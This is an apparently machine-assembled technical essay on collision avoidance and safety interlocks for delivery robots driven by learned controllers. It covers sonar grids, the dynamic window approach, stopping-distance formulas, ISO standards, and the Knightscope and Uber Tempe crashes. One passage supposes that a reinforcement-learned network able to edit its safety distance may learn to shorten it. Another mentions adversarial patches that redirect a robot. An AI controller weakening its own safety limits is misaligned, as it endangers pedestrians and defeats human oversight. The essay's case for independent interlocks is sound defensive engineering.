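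1. The software records the sonar readings in the grid, as before.
2. It gives each cell near the robot an obstacle value of *C*² × (*a* − *bd*), where *a* and *b* are constants. Because *C* is squared, a cell with a certainty of 10 counts a hundred times as much as one with a certainty of 1 at the same distance. The value falls to zero at the farthest cell in the window.
3. It divides the area around the robot into 72 sectors of 5°, adds up the values in each sector and smooths the totals across neighbouring sectors.
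4. It looks for groups of neighbouring sectors whose totals are below a threshold. These are the open directions, and the software usually chooses the group closest to the direction of the goal.
5. If the opening is no more than 90° wide, the robot steers through the middle. If it is wider, the robot steers 45° away from the edge nearest the goal, which keeps it at a steady distance from the obstacle.

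A doorway no longer pushes the robot back, because its posts fill some sectors and leave those between them open. Borenstein and Koren calculated that CARMEL could safely use passages as narrow as 1.34 m. The limit now comes from the sonars, which can't detect anything closer than 27 cm.

CARMEL drove through a field of vertical poles, each 19 mm thick and about 1.4 m from the next, at an average of 0.58 m/s. It also reliably avoided furniture and slowly walking people. At full speed, its sonars didn't always detect thinner poles of 13 mm. These tests used real sonars, so they are better evidence of everyday performance than the tests with hand-entered obstacles, but they don't cover people who run or step out suddenly.

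CARMEL later won a 1992 robot competition in which it had to find and visit ten objects. Kortenkamp reports in *Perception for Mobile Robot Navigation* that it took just under ten minutes, about half as long as any other robot. He also points out that other software cannot make the vector field histogram pass an obstacle on a particular side. A robot that always passed people on the right would be easier for them to predict, even if its route were sometimes longer.

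The method slows the robot when obstacles lie ahead or when it is turning sharply, but its speed formula adds a minimum of 4 cm/s, so it never stops the robot completely during normal steering. At that minimum speed, the example robot has less than 0.1 joules of kinetic energy, so an impact would be slight. But its motors could still press a person against a wall, and something else would have to stop the motors.

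Borenstein and Koren found that changing the threshold by a factor of three or four had little effect, but a threshold that is far too low keeps the robot out of narrow passages. If it is far too high, the robot drives towards an obstacle until further readings push the total above the threshold, which at high speed may be too late to avoid a collision.

### The dynamic window approach

*Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) introduced the dynamic window approach for robots whose wheels all steer together. The software evaluates combinations of forward speed and turning rate, each of which moves the robot along a straight line or an arc. It keeps only the combinations that the motors can reach before the next decision and from which the robot could stop before hitting an obstacle. It then scores these, typically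 for progress towards the goal, distance from obstacles and speed, and chooses the best.

Suppose the example robot is moving at 1 m/s with an obstacle 0.35 m ahead. If it can speed up as quickly as it can brake, it can reach any speed between 0.925 and 1.075 m/s in the next twentieth of a second. To be able to stop in time, its speed *v* must satisfy

0.05*v* + *v*²/3 ≤ 0.35

which gives a limit of about 0.95 m/s. Straight ahead, only speeds from 0.925 to 0.95 m/s remain. An arc that is free for the next 2 m would allow the full range, so the robot may well turn. If the obstacle had first appeared 0.2 m ahead, no reachable speed would have been low enough, and the robot could only have braked as hard as possible or turned away.

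*The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) reports that the method safely controlled the robot RHINO at up to 0.95 m/s among people. Later researchers produced formal proofs about versions of the method, under stated assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

The basic method treats a moving person as if they were standing still. Dobrevski and Skočaj criticise it for this in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, and for depending heavily on the settings used in scoring. If a person walks towards the example robot at 1.5 m/s, the method lets the robot drive at full speed until they are about 0.83 m apart. The robot then brakes, but if the person keeps walking, it is still moving at about 1.1 m/s when they collide. Most adults would stop or step aside, but someone looking at a phone might not.

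### Handing traps to a planner

Checking that the robot can stop doesn't ensure that it will reach its goal. Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, describe the original dynamic window approach as safe by construction, but note that some arrangements of obstacles keep the robot from ever getting there.

Several remedies for traps work without a planner. Hellström describes adding small random forces, which can free the robot, though it may soon drive back in. Another remedy is to store the places the robot has visited and add forces that push it away from them. Koren and Borenstein considered recovery rules of this kind but preferred a planner because the rules tended to produce roundabout routes.

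The vector field histogram includes a check for when to call a planner. When an obstacle forces the robot to turn left of the goal, the software keeps looking for openings on the left until the robot faces the goal again. If it finds none within 180°, it reports a trap. The robot then slows down and may stop while the planner uses the grid to compute a new route as a series of intermediate points.

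Allen had a simpler arrangement. If wrong sonar readings led it to choose a destination behind a wall, the push from the wall balanced the pull of the destination and the robot stopped. After a few seconds, a module called Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started looking for another free path.

Gat generalizes this into a design rule that fast control software should detect when it has failed, so that slower software can take over. Planners fail too. Gat describes researchers who had to run after a robot to press its emergency stop when it took a wrong turn.

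### Failures that endanger people

Traps and blocked doorways usually just strand the robot. It stands still or wanders in circles, and the delivery is late. A threshold that is too low has much the same effect. These failures are more serious when the robot gets stuck somewhere dangerous, such as in the middle of a road.

Oscillation is more serious because the robot keeps moving with considerable kinetic energy, about 40 joules for CARMEL at 0.8 m/s. CARMEL hit a wall, but it could have hit a person walking beside it. An interlock could stop such a robot if the sonars still detected the person in time.

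Avoiding one hazard can also push the robot into another. In Hellström's example, the push from an obstacle sends a robot off a pier and into the water. On a pavement, the same rule could push the example robot away from a pedestrian and into the path of a cyclist. One remedy is to replace the push with a sideways force that guides the robot around the obstacle in a safe direction, but the software then needs some information about which side is safe.

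Missed echoes are the hardest failure for an interlock to correct. Gat notes that they sometimes made purely reactive robots hit obstacles. A grid helps with a wall that the sonars detected a moment ago, because the wall stays in the grid after its echo disappears. But neither a grid nor an interlock that relies on the same sonars helps with a person who has never returned an echo.

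## What must a robot sense, and how far ahead, when a learned controller drives it?

The sensors on a conventional warehouse truck only have to suit the way its software drives. If the truck reverses only at a crawl into a charging bay, a bumper at the back may be enough, and the expensive sensors can go on the front. Nobody can guarantee that a learned controller will keep to such a pattern, so the sensors have to protect people from any movement the motors can produce.

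### What a learned controller takes away

A written specification lets an engineer list the situations a robot will meet and test each one. Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) does this for a truck that meets a person in a factory aisle. If the person stands in the middle, the truck has to stop. It is allowed to drive around them if it has 50 cm to spare on each side, though it might have to slow down and use smaller detection zones. If the gap between the truck and the wall would be 10 to 50 cm, the truck can drive at no more than 1.2 m/s, and the aisle needs extra warnings.

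Even here, Pilz gives obstacle avoidance no safety rating and relies on a separate safety stop. A learned controller doesn't change that. But a smaller detection zone is only safe if the truck makes the slow manoeuvre the engineer chose it for. On the example robot, the size of the zone therefore has to depend on the wheels' actual speed and direction, not on the manoeuvre the network was expected to make.

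Passing a test on one street also proves less, because the next street will look different. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single perception error can spread through a long sequence of actions. It also reports that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with what these models can do, so engineers have few measurements to use in place of the missing specification.

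The next command is hard to predict too. A network's outputs usually stay within a fixed range, but any value in that range can follow any other. A robot creeping past a pram may suddenly receive a command for full speed and a hard left turn.

If the example robot can reverse as fast as it drives forwards, it needs equally good sensors at the back. Alternatively, a safeguard outside the network can limit its reversing. For example, a separate circuit could hold the reversing speed to 0.3 m/s, which is slow enough for a rear bumper to protect a person who is standing still.

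A robot arm can also move up, down and sideways, so a scanner near the floor covers only part of the danger. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes an arm with built-in range sensors that adjusts its speed to moving objects nearby. The company says all the arm's safety features reach performance level d and its top speed is 10 m/s. At that speed, the tip would cover the arm's full reach of 0.9 m in less than a tenth of a second, so it can only move that fast while nobody is close.

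### Stopping distance

A robot keeps moving at its old speed until its brakes respond. It then slows down at a steady rate, so its average speed while braking is half of what it was before. This gives

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the response time and *a* the braking. With a response time of 0.2 s, the example robot needs 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m from its top speed.

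A response time of 0.2 s is realistic with a fast sensor. Sonair's ADAR One takes at least 0.11 s, and the bumper calculation allowed 0.05 s for the switch, software and brakes. Eight ordinary sonars that fire in turn are slower. A person may appear just after a pulse, so the robot could need 0.24 s to respond, or 0.43 s if the software waits for a second reading to rule out a phantom obstacle. The longer delay would make the stopping distance 1.4 m.

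The formula assumes that the robot doesn't speed up during the response time, but a learned controller may command it to. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s when a person becomes detectable. At a steady speed it would need 0.53 m to stop. If the network commands full acceleration at that moment, and the robot can speed up as quickly as it can brake, it reaches 1.3 m/s before the brakes respond and needs 0.79 m in total. The designer has to use the larger figure or calculate from top speed throughout.

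Top speed here means the greatest speed the hardware allows. If 1.5 m/s were only a setting in the driving software and the motors could reach 2.5 m/s, the robot would need 2.58 m to stop. A separate overspeed monitor allows the stopping distance to be calculated from the lower speed. Pilz lists such a monitor among the usual safety functions of driverless trucks, with a required performance level of c.

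The braking figure must also match the stop that the safety system triggers. In *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods*, Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) tested a truck at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that had no mechanical brake and coasted to a halt in an emergency stop. It slowed faster under controlled braking. If the example robot decelerated at only 0.5 m/s² while coasting, it would travel 2.25 m after the response time, three times its normal braking distance. With working brakes, a 5% downhill slope would add about 36 cm to its normal braking distance.

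### When the person is moving too

A person walking towards the robot closes some of the distance while the robot responds and brakes. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which covers industrial robots that work alongside people, has a formula that accounts for this, and ISO 10218-2:2025 has since adopted it. Engineers call the method speed and separation monitoring. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists it as one of four ways for robots and people to share a workspace. Another is limiting the force of contact.

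The formula gives the smallest distance at which the robot must start to respond:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

*S*ₕ is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. The usual assumption for a walking person is 1.6 m/s, and the example robot needs 0.2 s to respond and 1 s to brake, so *S*ₕ is 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 m. *S*ᵣ is the distance the robot travels during the response time, 0.30 m, and *S*ₛ is its braking distance, 0.75 m. Before margins, the required distance is 1.92 + 0.30 + 0.75 = 2.97 m, nearly three times the robot's stopping distance of 1.05 m.

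The last three terms are margins:

- *C* allows for a part of the body that gets past the edge of the detection zone before the sensor registers anything. If the sensor detects only legs, an outstretched hand may already be much closer. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices, takes 85 cm as the reach of an arm.
- *Z*_d allows for errors in the person's measured position. For sonar, a temperature error of 10 °C alone shifts the reading by about 6 cm at a distance of 3 m.
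- *Z*_r allows for errors in the robot's own position. An arm's control system calculates where the tip is from the angles of its joints, and small errors add up. On a mobile robot that carries its own sensors, this margin mainly has to cover parts that stick out beyond them, such as an open lid.

Adding 85 cm for reach and 6 cm for temperature brings the total to 3.88 m, almost the full range of the example robot's sonars. Sonair claims the ADAR One can detect a leg only within 2.5 m. That range would limit the example robot to about 1.3 m/s, even before margins.

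Each extra tenth of a second in the response time adds 31 cm, because the robot and the person approach each other at 3.1 m/s. If the robot can't detect people far enough ahead, it has to drive more slowly. This table shows the highest speed at which the example robot could still stop in time, without margins:

| Distance to the person | Person stands still | Person approaches at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
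| 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.04 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.46 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.96 m/s | 0.14 m/s |

The formula in ISO/TS 15066 was written for robot arms in workplaces, so for a delivery robot it is only an illustration. People on a pavement also run, and someone running towards the robot at 3 m/s covers 3.6 m before it has stopped. This raises the required distance to 4.65 m, which is beyond the range of the robot's sonars. Even when the formula holds, it only ensures that the robot is standing still by the time a person reaches it, and the person can still walk into it.

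### What ISO 3691-4 requires of driverless trucks

The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, is less demanding. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a truck must stop before its rigid parts touch a person standing still. The standard doesn't cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. Under this standard, the example robot would need to sense 1.05 m ahead instead of 2.97 m.

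Within that scope, ISO 3691-4 is stricter than the older European standard, EN 1525, which only required the detection system to generate a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to actually stop, so a manufacturer has to test the sensors and brakes together. Both person detection and brake control must reach performance level d. The 2020 edition sets no performance level for steering, although a steering fault could send a truck towards someone its sensors don't cover.

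*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes the test objects in the 2023 edition. One cylinder represents a standing person and another a person lying down. Both are dark, reflecting only 2% to 6% of the light that hits them, which makes them a demanding test for a laser scanner. Darkness doesn't affect sonar, which has more trouble detecting a fur coat.

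*Automated Guided Vehicle Bumper Test Method Development* (Norcross, Bostelman and Falco, 2015) gives the sizes of the corresponding cylinders in EN 1525 and the American truck standard B56.5. The standing cylinder is 7 cm in diameter and 40 cm tall, and the lying one is 20 cm in diameter and 60 cm long. A scanner that sweeps a flat plane 30 cm above the floor would detect the standing cylinder but pass over the lying one. The truck in the tests by Bostelman and colleagues had its safety scanner 10 cm above the floor, low enough to detect both.

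Norcross and colleagues also note that the standards permit very different forces. EN 1525 lets a bumper press on the standing cylinder with up to 250 newtons and on the lying one with up to 750, while B56.5 allows 134 newtons. Neither standard indicates that its limits are based on injury research.

B56.5 also has an explicit exception for a pedestrian who steps into the truck's path at the last instant. Bostelman and colleagues tested this case by winching a cylinder across the path of their moving truck. In the emergency-stop tests, the truck always stopped beyond the point where the cylinder crossed, so it would have hit anyone standing there.

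More sensor range does not help when a van hides a person until they step out. If the example robot is moving at full speed and the person steps out half a metre in front of it, the robot is still moving at about 1.3 m/s when it hits them. To stop in time for someone who steps out and then stands still, the robot must pass the van at no more than 0.96 m/s.

A delivery robot could not rely on the standard, because the current edition (ISO, 2023) excludes the additional hazards of trucks meant for public areas. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that industrial standards assume healthy adults who have learned about workplace risks. Children and elderly people in a public space may not know what a robot can do, or may be unable to get out of its way. Safety experts therefore had to adapt the industrial tests for two cleaning robots and a library robot in public places.

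### Requirements for the example robot

For a pavement, the example robot's sensors would need roughly the following properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Field of view | all the way around, with no gaps |
| Range | 2.97 m plus margins, or a lower top speed |
| Smallest object | a small child's leg |
| Height coverage | from close to the ground up to the top of the robot |
| Response time | at most 0.2 s, including any repeated readings |
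| Dirty or dead sensor | the robot stops |
| Independence | no use of the cameras, computer or power supply that the network needs |

Eight evenly spaced sonars leave gaps between their cones, so they don't meet the first requirement. The robot would need at least twelve, even if the cones had perfectly sharp edges.

Bumpers can also miss contacts. Norcross and colleagues tested a plastic bumper with a forward-facing switch, and it registered contacts from straight ahead and at about 30°, but not at larger angles. Contacts from the side are not rare on a robot that may turn at any moment. Norcross and colleagues proposed adding more switches and testing how bumpers respond to contacts from different directions.

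The height requirement is hard to meet for both low and high obstacles. A toddler may be only 80 cm tall, parts of a person lying down can be lower than 20 cm, and a shelf may hang at the height of the robot's lid with nothing below it. A single scanning plane can't detect all three. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns of a risk when a three-dimensional detection zone begins more than 20 cm above the floor, but it also advises against extending the zone down to the floor, because the sensor would register the floor as an obstacle. Kerbs and cobbles make this problem worse outdoors.

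*Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) reports tests of a system for detecting low objects, mounted on a real mobile robot. The system projects a laser line onto the floor about 50 cm from the robot, and a camera checks the line for breaks fifty times a second. The test objects included tools, factory parts and human body parts, each in four orientations. The system missed fewer than 5% of them, mostly outside the area where it worked best.

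This is useful as an extra layer. But the researchers worked under standard laboratory lighting, and even one miss in thirty would be far too many if the robot had no other way to detect a foot. A distance of 50 cm would also limit the example robot to 0.96 m/s, even if the person stood still.

A dead sonar receives no echo, just like a working one on an empty pavement, so the robot can't treat a missing echo as proof that the way is clear unless it also checks that the sonar works. Safety laser scanners monitor their front window for dirt and trigger a stop when too little light gets through. Ordinary sonars usually have no comparable check, though two with overlapping cones can reveal some faults when their readings disagree.

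The safety system's independence from the network's cameras matters because low sun or darkness could otherwise blind both at once. Li and colleagues also describe adversarial patches, visual patterns that attackers use to change what a robot does. If the safety system relied on the same images as the network, one patch might disable both systems.

It is sometimes acceptable for navigation and the safety stop to share a sensor. In Pilz's factory example, one safety laser scanner both protects people and supplies data for maps and navigation. Such a scanner detects most of its own faults and stops the truck, so a breakdown is less of a concern. But if the scanner fails to detect a glass door, neither the navigation nor the safety stop will respond to the door.

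The signal also needs its own route to the brakes. If a stop had to wait for the network to finish a series of 25 actions, the response time could rise by half a second. With that delay, the example robot's stopping distance would be 1.8 m, and the required separation from a walking person would be 4.52 m.

### The Knightscope collision

In July 2016, a security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The robot, a Knightscope K5, was about 1.5 m tall and weighed about 136 kg. The available accounts don't establish whether a learned controller was driving it, but the case shows how hard it is to protect a small child who moves unpredictably.

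The boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said the robot hit his head and he fell face down. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) quotes her as saying that the robot "did not stop and it kept moving forward". She said it ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break. She also said a security guard told her the same robot had hurt another child days earlier.

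Knightscope (2016) gave a different account in its incident report, in which the boy ran towards the robot, it veered left to avoid him, and he ran backwards into its front quarter. The robot stopped and he fell. The company acknowledged a scrape on his leg and a bruise with minor swelling, called the event a "freakish accident" and apologised. It also said that its robots had driven more than 25,000 miles without a reported incident.

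Knightscope's descriptions differ on when the robot stopped. Knightscope wrote in its report that the robot stopped when the boy ran into it. But KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* relays the company's description of the robot's video, in which the robot veers away and stops before he runs into it.

Knightscope also reported that the sensors had registered no vibration and that the motors had not shown the fault they normally show on meeting an obstacle. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) interprets this as the company agreeing that the sensors failed to register an obstacle correctly, but the company's statement does not go that far. The signals may be missing because the robot never pushed against the boy, or because a toddler offered too little resistance for a heavy robot to register the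 contact.

The K5 typically drove at about 1 mph, or 0.45 m/s. If it responded and braked like the example robot, it would have needed about 16 cm to stop, so a long stopping distance is unlikely to explain the collision. Under the separation formula, it would have begun to stop when a person walking towards it was about 95 cm away. Instead, by Knightscope's account, it tried to steer around the boy. Stopping earlier might not have prevented the boy from running into the robot, but a stationary robot could not have run over his foot.

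The shopping centre suspended its robot patrols after the collision.

### The cost of false stops

Larger safety distances make a robot less useful, especially on a narrow pavement. Suppose ten people a minute walk past the example robot at 1.4 m/s, each 1 m to its side. If the robot stops whenever anyone is within 2.97 m, each person stops it for about four seconds, so it stands still for up to 40 seconds of every minute. With a distance of 1.05 m, this falls to about 5 seconds. Most of these stops would be false, because a person who is only walking past is in no danger.

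Reflective surfaces also cause false stops. When the truck tested by Bostelman and colleagues approached a shiny flat plate, errors in the scanner data made the plate appear much closer than it was, and the truck repeatedly stopped and started. Manufacturers told the researchers that safety standards require such a sensor to shut down when it encounters a highly reflective surface, and recommended tilting the sensor or dulling the surface. Dulling surfaces is practical in a factory, but not on delivery routes lined with shop windows and parked cars.

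Unnecessary stops can create hazards. Pilz warns that a truck should not stop in front of an emergency exit, and that designers need to consider whether the load stays stable in a hard stop. On a pavement, a robot that stops suddenly may trip the person behind it.

The greater danger, mentioned in Sonair's manual, is that staff switch the protection off. A 4 m safety distance protects nobody once an operator has disabled the robot's sensors. False stops can lead staff to do this, so a designer has to include the expected number of false stops in the safety assessment.

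Slowing down gradually causes fewer full stops. According to the table above, the example robot could pass 1 m from a person at 0.48 m/s, about a third of its top speed, even if that person suddenly turned towards it. It could go faster if its sensors measured where each person was heading, but the software for this would be harder to check.

Staff also need a permitted way to move a robot that keeps stopping. ISO 3691-4 lets a truck drive with its person detection temporarily switched off in some areas with at least half a metre of clearance. The truck must go no faster than 0.3 m/s, about the speed the example robot's bumper allows, and there must be floor markings or extra warnings.

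## How does an interlock take the motors away from a learned controller?

Even when a sensor detects a person in time, its signal still has to reach the wheels. Meanwhile, the example robot's learned controller keeps sending the motors a new speed twenty times a second. An interlock has to keep these commands from taking effect without relying on the computer that sends them.

### From the bumper to the brake

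Suppose the robot is creeping past a shop entrance at 0.3 m/s when its bumper touches somebody's leg. The signal passes through four parts:

1. The bumper opens two normally closed switches. Each has its own wire, and one open switch is enough to stop the robot.
2. The wires lead to a safety controller, a small computer that only evaluates safety signals. If the two switches disagree, the safety controller stops the robot and refuses to restart it.
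3. The safety controller removes an enabling signal from the motor drive. The drive turns the motor by switching current through its windings in sequence, and without the enabling signal its transistors can't switch. Engineers call this safe torque off. The drive still receives "forward" from the network, but the motor produces no torque.
4. The safety controller also cuts the current to the brake. A spring pushes the brake closed and an electromagnet holds it open while the robot drives, so the brake closes whenever the current disappears, for whatever reason.

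The robot needs the brake because it would keep rolling after the motors stop producing torque. The earlier bumper calculation allowed 0.05 s from contact to the start of braking.

An interlock with duplicate parts can still stop the motors if one part fails. Some machines, for example, cut the motor current with relays, whose contacts can weld together. If one relay welds shut, a second relay in series still opens and cuts the current. But a welded relay doesn't affect normal driving, so the robot could run for months with only one working relay. The safety controller therefore checks before each start that both relays have opened.

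*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) explains how ISO 13849-1 classifies such circuits. In the simplest classes, one fault can disable the safety function. In the middle class, automatic tests look for faults, but the function can fail between tests. Circuits in the two highest classes keep working after any single fault, and those in the top class also have to withstand an accumulation of undetected faults.

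### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | What happens | Possible use on the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | power to the motors goes off immediately | bumper contact, or a fault in the safety system |
| 1 | the motors brake the robot, then their power goes off | emergency stop button, or a frozen computer |
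| 2 | the motors brake the robot and their power stays on | a person nearby |

A category 0 stop relies least on working electronics but gives the least control over the movement. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, an arm in a category 0 stop can leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as possible. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path.

A weakness of Category 1 is that it guarantees only the removal of power at the end. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* states that the controlled braking before it is not itself safety-relevant. ABB's IRC5 robot controller removes power after about one second, according to the manual chapter *Protective stop and emergency stop*. If the example robot had the same delay and its motors failed to brake, it would travel 1.5 m at full speed before the spring brake closed, and then another 0.75 m before it stopped.

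A speed check makes a braking failure much less dangerous. After 0.1 s of normal braking, the robot should have slowed from 1.5 to 1.35 m/s. If it hasn't, the safety controller can switch to a category 0 stop, and the failed braking adds only 15 cm to the stopping distance. The drive also has to ignore the network's speed commands as soon as the stop begins.

Category 2 suits the many short stops a robot makes for pedestrians. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the robot chapter of its Technical Manual, describes this kind of stop as a monitored standstill, in which the motors keep their power but any movement triggers an immediate stop. The robot may restart automatically once the protected space is confirmed clear of people. According to JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*, which summarises the standard, an emergency stop must use category 0 or 1, not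 category 2, and must override every other function.

A network can command almost any movement, so the stop may begin at an awkward moment, such as when an arm is halfway through lifting a load. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing the robot's authorisation at random points, comparing what the robot does with an approved plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

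### Speed limits, watchdogs and resets

An interlock can also enforce a speed limit that depends on how close people are. By the earlier separation calculation, the example robot can drive at 1.5 m/s when somebody walking towards it is 3 m away, but only at 1.04 m/s when they are 2 m away. OSHA says that any speed limit used for safety should have its own safety function to check that the robot stays within it.

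The network needs time to slow the robot before the interlock stops it. Braking from 1.5 to 1.04 m/s takes 0.31 s. If the interlock waited that long and the network did not slow the robot, the robot and the person would get 0.95 m closer before the stop began. The designer can start the slower zone about a metre further out, or have the interlock check throughout that the robot is slowing. A safety filter could also lower the speed command.

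Some speed limits apply only in certain places, such as near a school entrance. These are harder to enforce because the robot's position usually comes from its navigation software. If that software places the robot on the wrong street, the limit doesn't apply where it should.

A watchdog is a timer that stops the robot unless a computer keeps resetting it. The example robot's computer sends a command every 0.05 s, so a watchdog set to 0.1 s would tolerate one late command. If the computer froze while the robot was moving at full speed, the robot would travel at most 15 cm before the stop began.

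The watchdog only detects when commands stop arriving. A computer that sends nonsense on time will keep resetting it. A network that outputs long action chunks can also freeze without triggering the watchdog, because other software is still carrying out the remaining actions. It helps to reset the watchdog only when the command was computed from a recent camera image.

The watchdog also has to be separate from the computer it monitors. If both used the same clock and that clock stopped, the watchdog's timer would stop too. Hauke and colleagues reject a watchdog on the same chip as the computer unless the chip meets special separation requirements.

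On a robot arm, the interlock can limit the angle, speed and force of each joint. It should check measured angles, because a faulty joint may not follow its command. OSHA describes arms that have torque sensors in every joint and slow or stop when they touch someone. The permitted force depends on the part of the body touched, and no contact with the face, temples or throat is acceptable.

After a stop, the designer must decide what allows the robot to move again. An automatic restart is reasonable when a pedestrian has walked past. After a bumper contact, a child may be lying in a sensor's blind spot, so somebody should look around the robot before pressing a reset button. The reset should respond when the person releases the button, so that a jammed or taped-down button doesn't clear every stop. Resetting the robot, like releasing an emergency stop, should permit movement but not start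 it.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function from a to e, partly by its average rate of dangerous failures. The limits in this table come from a chart in Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024):

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 years |
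| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Designers choose the required level by asking how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. An 80 kg robot could break an elderly person's hip, and it is constantly around people. It therefore needs level d if people can usually get out of its way, and level e if they can't.

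The rate covers the whole safety function, so the failure rates of its parts add up. If the sensor, safety controller, drive and brake each had 3 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, each would meet level d on its own, but together they would have 12 in 10 million hours, which meets only level c.

A stop that runs only on the driving computer would rate even lower. Hauke and colleagues say complex electronics such as microprocessors generally don't count as well-tried components, and a single untested channel without well-tried components can reach level b at most. Regular testing can raise a single channel to level d, but the tests normally have to run at least a hundred times as often as the safety function has to act. If ten pedestrians a minute trigger the stop, it needs about 17 tests a second. Alternatively, the test can run during each stop, if it detects a failure early enough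 to halt the robot another way.

A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from doing its job. It can hurt someone only if a person needs protection before anyone notices the fault. In a fleet of a thousand robots that each run ten hours a day, level d allows from about one such failure every three years to nearly four a year.

The rate doesn't measure how often the robot hits people. A robot with a perfectly working interlock can still collide with someone who steps out from behind a van or whose coat absorbs the sonar pulse. The rate also excludes mistakes such as entering a safety distance as 1 m instead of 3 m. The standard's requirements for the design process are meant to prevent such mistakes. The quality of the network isn't part of the rate either, although a worse network will need the interlock more often.

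### Keeping the interlock independent

The learned controller should have no way to write to the interlock. It can read the current speed limit, but it can't raise the limit, shorten a safety distance or reset the interlock. This protects against software errors and attackers, and it also keeps the controller from learning to weaken the interlock. If reinforcement learning rewards fast deliveries, for example, a network that can change the safety distance may learn to shorten it.

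The network and the interlock also shouldn't share a sensor, power supply or software if a single failure could disable both. Suppose the interlock has two channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and the robot checks both after every ten-hour day. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail on the same day about once in a billion hours. But if 2% of failures affect both channels at once, this will happen about 200 times as often, almost always because of a shared cause.

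The example robot's power supply could have such a fault. Suppose one voltage converter supplies both the camera and the sonars, and its output drops from 5 to 4 volts. The camera freezes on a picture of an empty pavement. The sonars keep working, but their pulses are so weak that they detect people only within 1 m. The computer is still sending commands, so the watchdog doesn't trigger, and the robot accelerates to full speed.

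The interlock triggers only when somebody walking towards the robot comes within 1 m. With a response time of 0.2 s, the robot is still moving at about 1.3 m/s when they collide. A separate supply for the sonars would prevent this, as would a voltage monitor that stops the robot before the sonars lose range. Sharing the battery is less of a problem, because a completely dead battery leaves the motors without torque and closes the spring brake.

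Any lost signal has to stop the robot, as with the normally closed bump switches, so that a broken wire isn't mistaken for a clear path.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

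| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 19.8 m/s | radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | about 20 m/s | the classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 19.9 m/s | the software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | 19.6 m/s | the classification returns to "other", partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
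| 1.2 s | 19.3 m/s | the software predicts a collision and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 18.1 m/s | the suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 17.4 m/s | the human operator takes the steering wheel |

The speed fell slightly before the impact because the car was approaching a planned turn. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's previous positions, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road.

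Uber had programmed the one-second suppression because it was worried about false alarms. The suppression applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alarm sounded when the suppression began. If even the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software didn't brake hard to make it less severe.

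The car covered about 22 m in the last 1.2 s. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in just under 21 m. If the brakes had taken 0.2 s to respond, it would have hit the woman at about 6 m/s. If the software had started braking immediately but kept to its jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 15.5 m/s.

Volvo later simulated its own system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system braked 1.4 s before the original time of impact and avoided her in 17 cases, partly because slowing the car gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s).

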